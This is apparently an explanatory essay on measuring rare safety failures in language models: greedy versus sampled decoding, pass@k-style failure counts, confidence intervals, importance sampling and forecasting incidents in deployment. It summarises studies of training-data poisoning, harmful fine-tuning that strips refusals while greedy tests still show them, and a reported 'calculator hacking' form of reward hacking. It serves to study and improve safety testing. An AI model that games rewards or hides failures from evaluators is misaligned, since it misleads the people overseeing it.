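Greedy and sampled averages were close in two experiments that compared them directly. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant bad examples in a model's training data, tested three models under 16 versions of the attack. The attack succeeded in 38.4% of greedy answers and 38.9% of answers sampled at temperature 0.7. The typical difference for a single version was 1.8 percentage points, and the versions ranked almost identically under both methods (rank correlation 0.991).

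*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studied models that stop refusing harmful requests when software compresses the stored results of earlier tokens to save memory. It repeated its greedy test on 520 such requests at temperature 0.6, with three seeds for each of four models. Across the 12 sampled runs, the rate at which refusals flipped differed from the greedy rate by at most 4.66 points, and in the run that differed most, sampling produced fewer flips. The paper concludes that greedy decoding closely estimates the underlying rate.

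That conclusion is reasonable for attacks that often succeed, but not for rare failures. A difference of 1.8 points matters little when the rate is 38%, but it would be six times Olmo-3-7B's greedy failure rate of 0.3%. Both experiments also used fairly low temperatures and top-p sampling, so they provide little evidence about the rare answers Angell and colleagues studied, at temperature 1 with no tokens removed.

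Even when greedy and sampled tests give similar average failure rates, the prompts that fail may differ. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three levels of numerical precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 answers from 161 combinations of these settings. For vulnerable models, decisions became much less stable as the temperature rose, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The instability measure reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0.

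Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 prompts under greedy decoding, while under sampling it fails on every prompt with a probability of 20%. The average failure rate is 20% in both cases. A developer who fixes only the 20 prompts that failed under greedy decoding has done nothing about the other 80, which produce four fifths of the failures under sampling.

Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, makes the effect of temperature worse. The combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of the separate effects. The 4-bit versions of seven of the nine models had the same attack success rate as the originals or a lower one. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. An evaluator can therefore study temperature without repeating every test at every precision, at least for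 strongly aligned models.

Average failure rates can also differ between greedy decoding and sampling. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines Booster, a defence applied in advance to help a safe model resist harmful fine-tuning. Attackers use this kind of fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals by retraining it on harmful examples. After the attack, the defended model looks safe under greedy decoding but fails under sampling, because the attack moves probability from refusal tokens to compliant ones while leaving a refusal token the most likely.

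The result resembles the earlier example in which "Sorry" had a probability of 0.40 and two compliant openings shared the other 0.60. If the probability of "Sorry" had been 0.90 before the attack, compliance at temperature 1 would have risen from 10% to 60%, and every greedy test would still record a refusal.

A greedy test is especially weak for judging a defence like this one. It detects damage only when a compliant token becomes more probable than the refusal token, so a defence can pass by keeping the refusal token just slightly more probable. The paper proposes a different defence, applied during the fine-tuning, that penalises the shift in probability over many steps of the attack, and reports that this consistently reduces harmful answers under sampling.

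### Failures that greedy decoding overstates

Greedy decoding can also produce failures that are less common under sampling. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS 20B failed in about 8% of answers at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' failure rates changed little. Most of the failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, which Broadwater counts as a failure along with harmful answers and answers without a clear refusal.

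| What counts as a failure at temperature 0 | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| The above and answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| The above and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The definition of failure changes the comparison more than any decoding setting. Gemma 3N E4B fails about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS 20B by the narrowest definition, 11 times as often by the middle one and 2.5 times as often by the widest. The judge's gibberish label covered both repetitive nonsense and answers that stop mid-sentence. Greedy decoding is prone to repetition, so it may well have caused much of the gibberish, but Broadwater doesn't test this. Whatever the cause, a service that ran GPT-OSS 20B at temperature 0.8 would have fewer failures than the greedy test predicts.

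Full compliance can also become rarer. In Larsen's experiment, compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, where the labels were least stable. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. Another possibility is that the model complies with some requests under greedy decoding but mostly refuses them under sampling.

Greedy decoding also leaks memorised training data more often than a single random draw does. A leak requires the model to reproduce one particular text exactly. Suppose the text has 50 tokens and each is the most probable next token, with a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding then reproduces the text every time. A random draw at temperature 1 has to produce the right token 50 times in a row, which happens with a probability of 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%.

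*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found this pattern in practice. Greedy decoding extracted more training sequences than a single draw from any random method tested. But repeated draws overtook it after about 3 to 20 attempts in all but one case, which took 81. According to the paper, comparing methods on one draw each makes random decoding look much safer than it is against an attacker who can repeat the request.

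Greedy decoding has this advantage only when the failure is one specific, highly probable sequence, but a model can comply with most harmful requests in many ways.

### The case for greedy testing

If a service runs at temperature 0, a greedy test measures the setting its users get. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical services because the models' decisions are most stable there. On average over the four models, 7.8% of requests got more than one label at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. But failures can be stable too. If the most probable answer to a request is harmful, the model will almost certainly give it at temperature 0.

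Greedy results are also easier to compare. Two evaluators testing the same model don't have to agree on a temperature, a top-p threshold or a number of draws, and a developer comparing two versions of a model doesn't have to separate real changes from random variation due to sampling. Near-ties between tokens and judge noise still cause some variation, but sampling adds more.

Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding often scores better than sampling on capability tests. When the danger is in what a model can do, such as writing working attack code, one greedy answer may therefore be closer to the model's best work than one random sample. An attacker who can check the results and keep the best of many samples may still get a better result than either.

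Joshi and colleagues argue, by contrast, that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare, dangerous outputs, and that a single score from one fixed answer per prompt encourages developers to fit their models to the quirks of the test. They want "distributional reproducibility", meaning that the frequencies of different outcomes, rather than the exact text, stay the same across seeds, machines and server loads. They also point out that determinism makes a known exploit reliably reproducible. This helps attackers as much as it helps developers who want to fix the problem.

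Their argument about rare outputs fits the results of Angell and colleagues and is compatible with the close averages in *PoisonForge*. An evaluator can get a good estimate of a common failure rate from a greedy test but learn almost nothing about failures that occur once in 1,000 answers.

Cost is the most common reason for taking one answer per prompt, but it is a weak reason for small models. Broadwater estimates that three answers to each of 225 prompts cost $0.06 per model, including judging, and that 50 answers to each cost $0.95. At that rate, 10,000 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests would cost about $260. These figures assume short answers and a price of about five cents per million tokens. A large model that reasons at length before answering could cost hundreds of times more.

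When an evaluator can collect only a limited number of answers, testing more prompts may be better than drawing more answers to each one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, with 25 versions of each. In 100 draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their most harmful rewording. A greedy test of many wordings might catch some of this, but Angell and colleagues caution that much of the shift caused by rewording would not show up under greedy decoding or with few samples.

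A low-compute compromise is to collect one greedy answer and one sampled answer for every prompt and compare the two totals. With 1,000 prompts, the single draws estimate the average sampled failure rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. That is enough to expose a model like the one in the Booster example, which refuses every time under greedy decoding and complies in 60% of draws. But 1,000 draws are far too few to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

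## How should failures be counted across repeated samples?

Suppose an evaluator draws 20 answers to each of 100 prompts and the judge labels all 2,000 correctly. The reported failure rate still depends on how the evaluator combines the 20 labels for each prompt. Imagine two models again, this time with higher failure rates. Model A always fails on 5 of the 100 prompts and never on the other 95. Model B has a 5% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt.

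| Count | Model A | Model B (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Any-of-20 rate | 5% | 64% |
| All-of-20 rate | 5% | practically 0 |
| Prompts with "failure" as the majority label | 5% | practically 0 |
| Average worst-of-20 score (safe = 1, failure = 0) | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Prompts with p(x) above 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Prompts with p(x) above 10% | 5% | 0% |

All the counts agree on model A because each of its prompts gets the same label on every sample. Model B can look much worse than model A or perfectly safe, depending on which count the evaluator reports.

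### What each count measures

The *mean failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of answers. If users send prompts like these once each, it estimates the share of answers that will be harmful. But it can't distinguish model A from model B. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) makes the same point about the accuracy of models tested on multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. An average of 0.5 can come from a model that gets the same half of the questions right in every order, or from one that has a 50% chance of getting each question right.

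In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. They measure consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs of each task have the same outcome and 0 if half the runs of each task succeed. Model A would score 1 and model B about 0.82, a small gap for two such different models. A model that failed 0.1% of the time on every prompt would score above 0.99, so the measure is of little use for rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues designed it for ordinary tasks rather than attacks. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

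The *any-of-k rate* estimates the share of prompts that would produce at least one harmful answer if someone tried each prompt *k* times, so it is suited to measuring the risk from a persistent attacker. The rate can't be interpreted without *k*, because model B's rate is 5% for one sample, 23% for five, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100, while model A's stays at 5%. It also gives a prompt that fails once in 20 samples the same weight as one that fails every time, and a single false positive from the judge is enough to count a safe prompt as a failure.

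The *all-of-k rate* estimates how many prompts produce a harmful answer practically every time. For model B it is 0.05<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>, even though 5% of its answers are harmful. Subtracting the all-of-k rate from the any-of-k rate gives the share of prompts with mixed labels, which is zero for model A and 64% for model B. *Metric assessment protocol* proposes the equivalent subtraction for correct answers.

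The *majority label* hides minority failures, as Larsen's examples showed, and model B is an extreme case. A prompt would need at least 11 failures in 20 samples to be labelled a "failure", which would happen about once in two billion prompts. Wang notes that averaging over samples leaves the expected score unchanged, while majority voting changes it, in this case from 5% to almost zero. Majority voting is appropriate only if the service draws several answers and acts on the most common one.

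The *worst-of-k score*, or worst-at-k, takes the lowest of each prompt's *k* scores and averages these over prompts. With pass-or-fail labels it equals 1 minus the any-of-k rate, so it adds information only when the judge grades answers on a scale. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) grades some safety questions only as safe or unsafe, such as whether the model recommends codeine for a child, and others on a scale, such as how fully an answer controls the risks of adjusting blood-pressure drugs for a patient with kidney disease. If a model answered each question ten times, the lowest score on the codeine question would show only whether any of the ten answers was unsafe. On the blood-pressure question, it would also show how poorly the worst answer controlled the risks. The worst-of-k score doesn't measure how often such an answer occurs, and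 it can only stay the same or fall as *k* rises.

The *share of prompts with p(x) above a threshold* estimates how many prompts fail often enough to matter, where the evaluator chooses the threshold. Because p(x) is unknown, an evaluator might use the observed rates instead and count every prompt that fails in at least 10% of its samples. Model B's 100 prompts each have a true failure rate of 5%, but with 20 samples each, about 26 of them would fail at least twice and so reach that threshold. With 200 samples each, fewer than 1% would.

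*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) defines G-Pass@k as the probability that at least a fraction τ of *k* samples are correct. If failures are counted instead of correct answers, this becomes the any-of-k rate when τ is very small and the all-of-k rate when τ is 1. The threshold τ makes the definition precise, but the result still depends on *k*.

### Estimating the any-of-k rate

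With 20 samples per prompt, the any-of-20 rate is simply the share of prompts with at least one failure. To estimate an any-of-5 rate, an evaluator could look at the first five samples and ignore the other 15, but this wastes data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator that uses all of them. For a prompt with *c* failures in *n* samples, it is

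$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* samples, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* safe ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group of *k* contains no failure, and 1 minus the fraction is the chance that it contains at least one. For example, if one of 20 samples fails, a random group of five excludes it 75% of the time, so the estimate is 25%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all the prompts.

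Chen and colleagues used the estimator for successes when they introduced Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI. They estimated how often at least one of *k* programs would pass its tests, a rate they call pass@k and credit to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. They drew 200 programs per problem and estimated pass@k for *k* up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

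Chen and colleagues show that estimating the any-of-*k* failure rate as 1 − (1 − p̂)<sup>k</sup>, where p̂ is the observed failure rate *c*/*n*, is biased. The bias makes a model look safer than it is. For a prompt with one failure in 20 samples, this formula gives an any-of-20 rate of 64%, while the unbiased estimator gives 100% because the prompt did fail within 20 samples. For a prompt with no failures, both give zero. Over many prompts, the formula would average about 48% for model B instead of the correct 64%.

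*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the unbiased estimator assumes independent draws for the same prompt and an *n* that is reasonably large relative to *k*. It criticises evaluators who take *n* to be the number of tests run on a single program. A safety evaluator would make a similar mistake by treating one answer to each of 20 rewordings as 20 samples for one prompt. The estimator also can't calculate an any-of-100 rate from only 20 samples.

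The best temperature for finding a success also depends on *k*. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with 100, because more varied programs are more likely to include one that works. If harmful answers behave the same way, an attacker with 100 tries would choose a higher temperature than an attacker with one. An any-of-100 rate measured at a low temperature would then understate the risk.

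### Counts of successes

Much of the work on repeated sampling counts successes, which reverses the meaning of "any" and "all". Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested AI agents as customer-service staff for a shop and an airline. A language model played the customer, and a program checked whether the agent had left the company's database in the correct state and given the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues proposed *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. For *c* successes in *n* attempts, its estimator is

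$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k is the share of tasks that succeed in all *k* attempts, so the any-of-k failure rate is 1 − pass^k. Pass@k is the share that succeed at least once, so the all-of-k failure rate is 1 − pass@k. Using pass@k to measure safety would count a prompt as safe even if the model refused it in only one of *k* attempts.

The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%, so it failed at least once in eight attempts on more than three quarters of the tasks. This result falls between those expected from models A and B. An agent like model A, which always succeeded on 61% of the tasks and never on the rest, would have a pass^8 of 61%, while one like model B, with a 61% chance on every task, would have a pass^8 of only about 2%. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer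 at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably began with the customer's wording.

Dividing the all-of-*k* failure rate by the mean failure rate gives a measure of repeatability that depends less on how common failures are. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of this kind of test for Southeast Asian languages, does the same for successes, dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. For failures, the ratio is the chance that a failure, once seen, will recur in all of the next *k* − 1 samples. With *k* = 2, this is 100% for model A and 5% for model B. Two samples per prompt are enough to tell these models apart, because model A will fail twice on 5 of the 100 prompts, while model B will usually not fail twice on any.

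*Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training models to produce checkable logical reasoning, instead divides the all-of-n rate by the any-of-n rate. It also claims that the all-of-n rate is high if and only if the right answer is the most common one, which isn't quite correct. A right answer with a probability of 60% is the most common one, but it appears in all of eight samples less than 2% of the time.

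### How precise is the mean failure rate?

A different set of prompts or a new set of samples would have produced a slightly different mean. To express this uncertainty, let *n* now be the number of prompts and *k* the number of samples for each. The variance of the estimated mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance of p(x) between prompts, and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the within-prompt variance, p(x)(1 − p(x)), averaged over prompts. The *standard error*, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is the square root of the whole expression. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces only the σ<sub>w</sub>² term, while testing more prompts reduces both terms.

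For model A, σ<sub>b</sub>² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and σ<sub>w</sub>² is zero, since answers to the same prompt never differ. The standard error is √(0.0475/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. For model B, σ<sub>b</sub>² is zero and σ<sub>w</sub>² is 0.0475, so the standard error is √(0.0475/2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points.

An evaluator who treated all 2,000 outputs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.5 points for both models. This is correct for model B but too small for model A by a factor of about 4.5, because 19 of the 20 answers to each of its prompts add no information. Miller warns against pooling answers and recommends averaging the scores for each question first, then calculating the standard error from how much those averages differ between questions. This method gives about 2.2 points for model A and 0.5 for model B, and the evaluator doesn't need to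 know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

The same problem arises when prompts resemble each other. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A safety test might contain five rewordings of each of 20 requests. If all five of model A's failing prompts were rewordings of one request, the evidence would amount to one failing request in 20, with a standard error of about 4.9 points.

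Evaluators usually turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.7% to 9.3% for model A. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. *Position* (2025) argues against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also perform poorly, and it recommends Bayesian intervals or more suitable classical ones. One classical method, which calculates the binomial probabilities exactly, gives 1.6% to 11.3% for model A's 5 failing prompts out of 100. Both limits are higher than those of the bell-curve interval, which therefore makes model A look slightly too safe.

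The standard error is smaller when an evaluator compares two models on the same prompts. Suppose a new version of model A fails on four of the original five prompts and no others. Treating the results as two unrelated tests would give an improvement of 1 point with a standard error of about 2.9 points. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt gives a standard error of about 1 point, because their results differ on only one of the 100 prompts. Wang finds that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems created by Chen and colleagues, a gap between two typical models has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging over samples, but only 2 to 4 points with both.

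### These prompts or prompts like them?

Model A's standard error of 2.2 points describes uncertainty about prompts like the 100 in the test. Its result on those 100 prompts has no uncertainty, because new samples would give the same result. The pooled figure of 0.5 points is therefore wrong for model A in both cases.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, bases its guidance on the distinction between *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in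 generalized accuracy.

Wang argues that most tests should account for the choice of questions, unless the specific ones used matter in themselves, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. This exception applies to a developer checking whether a new version still fails on five known prompts, but not to one who wants to know how the model will treat other users' requests.

Keller and colleagues also recommend estimating the variation between and within questions with a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a statistical method common in other fields. A simple version assigns each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes the difficulties follow a bell curve. The ability minus the difficulty equals the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. A language model therefore has a 50% chance of answering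 correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Fitting the GLMM to all the results together shows how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question.

Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 language models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The estimated accuracies were similar to plain averages, but the confidence intervals were narrower. The researchers also found a real counterpart to models A and B. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables of data and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, results varied more from question to question, but answers to the same question were more consistent, as with model A. On the logic questions, more of the variation was between answers to the same question, as with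 model B.

The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, which look doubtful for some safety tests. Model A's prompts have failure probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so their log-odds are infinite and their difficulties form two separate clumps, which a single bell curve would fit badly. NIST says that a GLMM offers some ways to check its assumptions, and an evaluator with a few repeatable failures among many safe prompts would need to use them.

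### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller argues against lowering the temperature to get a more precise result, even though answers vary less at a low temperature. If a test has one-token answers and the failure probability p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, then at temperature 1 the variance between prompts is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Under greedy decoding, every prompt with p(x) above 0.5 always fails and every other prompt always passes. The variance within prompts falls to zero, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

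The total variance is still 1/4, so one greedy answer per prompt estimates the overall failure rate no more precisely than one random draw. It only looks more precise because reruns agree, which also means that repeating the test can't reduce the variance. At temperature 1, averaging *k* samples per prompt reduces the total to 1/12 + 1/(6*k*). Two samples cut it by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

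With one pass-or-fail label per prompt, the total variance is always p̄(1 − p̄), so lowering the temperature can reduce it only by changing the mean failure rate p̄. In Miller's true-or-false test described earlier, greedy decoding raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, which lowers the total variance from 2/9 to 3/16. But an evaluator who wanted the score at temperature 1 would then be estimating 3/4 instead of 2/3.

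If a model answers in a single token, Miller suggests recording the token's probability instead of sampling an answer. This removes the variance within prompts without changing the mean. This method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, so for those he recommends drawing more samples.

### When no sample fails

If none of a prompt's samples fail, the variance formula gives a standard error of zero, but the prompt may still have a substantial failure probability. *k* independent samples are all safe with probability (1 − p(x))<sup>k</sup>. Setting this to 5%, as for the lower limit when every rerun fails, gives the 95% upper limit:

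$$p_{\text{high}} = 1-0.05^{1/k}$$

| Samples, none failing | 95% upper limit on p(x) | Chance of seeing at least one failure if p(x) = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically 100% |

Twenty safe answers therefore still allow a failure rate of up to about 14%. For larger values of *k*, the upper limit is close to 3/*k*. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 1% needs 299 samples. Each of Model B's 100 prompts fails 5% of the time, but about 36 of them will show no failures in 20 samples.

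If all 2,000 outputs are safe, an evaluator who doesn't know how failures are distributed should also base the upper limit on the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the upper limit on the mean failure rate is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the 2,000 outputs instead gives 0.15%, which is correct for a model like B, whose prompts all have the same failure probability. But a model like A could fail every time on 2% of all possible prompts, and a random selection of 100 would contain none of them 13% of the time. Sampling one answer to each of 2,000 different prompts would have justified the 0.15% limit.

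Simple counting becomes very expensive for rarer failures. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, which means sampling from a different model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. They make the different model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations (the numbers it passes from layer to layer), which makes harmful answers more likely. They then weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model compared with the altered one:

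$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i)$$

Here *Q* is the answer's probability under the altered model. As before, *P* is its probability under the original model and *h* is the judge's label. For example, if 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 2,000 times less probable under the original model, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

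Angell and colleagues report that this method can estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples drawn the ordinary way would contain no failures 95% of the time. In their tests on harmful requests and other kinds of misbehaviour, the method matched brute-force sampling's estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The altered model has to give the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If it almost never gives some harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, a few hundred samples will probably miss that answer and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. The method also requires access to the model's activations and token probabilities, so outside testers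 can use it on open models but generally not on models available only through an API.

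## How often will a rare sampled failure occur in use?

An estimate of p(x) covers one prompt, so to predict incidents an evaluator also has to know how often people send each prompt. Let *q(x)* be the share of all queries that consist of the prompt *x*, and let *N* be the number of queries in some period, such as a day. A random query is *x* and gets a harmful answer with probability q(x)p(x). Adding this up over all prompts gives the chance that a random query fails, and multiplying by *N* gives the expected number of incidents:

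$$\text{expected incidents} = N\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)$$

If the sum is one in a million, a million queries produce one incident on average. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%. A service with a million queries a day would have no incidents on 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote but treat the chance and the expected number as equal, which is a good approximation only when the expected number is well below 1.

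| Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 incidents a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for this reason, events developers almost never see in testing can become prominent in public use.

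The formula treats repeatable and sampled failures alike. Here is an imaginary service with about a million queries a day:

| Kind of prompt | Queries per day | Failure probability | Expected incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 999,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Harmful requests the model usually refuses | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| One prompt that always fails | 2 | 1 | 2 |

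The prompt that always fails causes about two thirds of the incidents, although it arrives only twice a day. If it arrived once a month, sampled failures would cause about 97% of incidents.

### When test prompts differ from real ones

Safety tests rarely contain prompts in the proportions that users send them. Suppose a model fails in 2% of its answers on a test made up entirely of harmful requests. If one real query in 10,000 resembles those requests, the expected number of incidents is two per million queries, compared with 20,000 if the 2% rate applied to every query. If the true share is one in 1,000, the expected number is 20 per million, so a tenfold error in the share causes a tenfold error in the forecast.

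One solution is to test on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model counts the failures. Common prompts appear in the sample more often than rare ones, so the share of failing replies estimates the sum of q(x)p(x) without anyone needing to know q(x) for any single prompt.

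Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with the rates measured after release, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and several GPT-5 models. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave was right 54% of the time.

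The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) that had appeared with GPT-5.1. The measured rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the model's tools behave, and much less to changes in what users ask. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had been perfect.

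Overall, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

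These results don't yet extend to one-in-a-million failures. An evaluator would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, by the calculation for samples with no failures. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million across all four models they studied. The same judge labelled the replies before and after release. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 100,000, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too high but will still agree.

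OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of chats, their forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### Clustered failures and retries

The expected number of incidents doesn't depend on whether failures are independent, but the chance of at least one does. Suppose users send a popular prompt 10,000 times a day and each answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful. If the model writes a new answer each time, there is an average of one incident a day and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. If the service instead writes one answer each morning and reuses it all day, the average is still one incident a day. But the harmful answer appears on only about one day in 10,000, and on that day all 10,000 requests receive it. Someone who tested this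 service for a month would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

Failures can also cluster less extremely when many conversations share something that changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A million conversations from one week are therefore weaker evidence about failure rates over the next year than a million spread over several months.

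Retries increase *N* for particular prompts. Suppose 1,000 people each send a request with a failure probability of one in 1,000. About one person gets a harmful answer if everyone tries once, and about 20 do if everyone tries up to 20 times. Retries make no difference for a prompt that always fails, since everyone gets the harmful answer on the first attempt. For a rare sampled failure, they multiply both the number of people affected and an attacker's chance of success by nearly the number of attempts.

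If the logs used to estimate q(x) include retries, an evaluator can account for them by counting every attempt as a query. But if a new model refuses more often than its predecessor, users may retry more often than they did in the old logs. The simulation by Williams and colleagues may miss this change because it generates only one reply per conversation, although they report that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their early estimates.

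### How rewording changes the failure probability

People who retry often reword their request, which gives them a new prompt with its own failure probability. The 25 rewordings per request that Angell and colleagues tested were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to get past a model's refusals, yet they shifted the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. These are the estimates for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes:

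| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose by a factor of about 2 million. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates will exaggerate the effect somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed it. With the most harmful rewording of each request, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 100 draws rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

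Some paraphrases changed the meaning of the request. One original request asked for help with a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The paraphrase omitted the trickery and asked how to proceed legally, while still admitting that the customer was at fault. A model might reasonably help more with the second version. Angell and colleagues say that the paraphrases generally kept the meaning, but a few like this one would make wording alone appear to have a larger effect than it does.

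The failure probability of one wording is a poor guide to the failure rate for its topic. Suppose users choose equally often among 26 wordings, and Llama-3.1-8B fails 28% of the time on one of them and 1.3 times in 10 million on each of the rest. The average for the topic is about 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the rate for any of the other 25 wordings. Nearly all of that average comes from one wording, so the forecast depends on how many people use it. A test that carefully measures one prompt per topic would probably miss that wording.

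### Importance sampling for many prompts

A forecast that covers many wordings needs many small probabilities, which is where the saving from importance sampling matters. The method estimates p(x) by reweighting answers from an altered model that fails more often. If p̂(x<sub>i</sub>) is its estimate for the *i*-th of *m* prompts drawn at random from real use, the expected number of incidents in *N* queries is about

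$$\frac{N}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat p(x_i)$$

Angell and colleagues haven't yet applied their method to a random sample of ordinary queries, and they name this as valuable future work.

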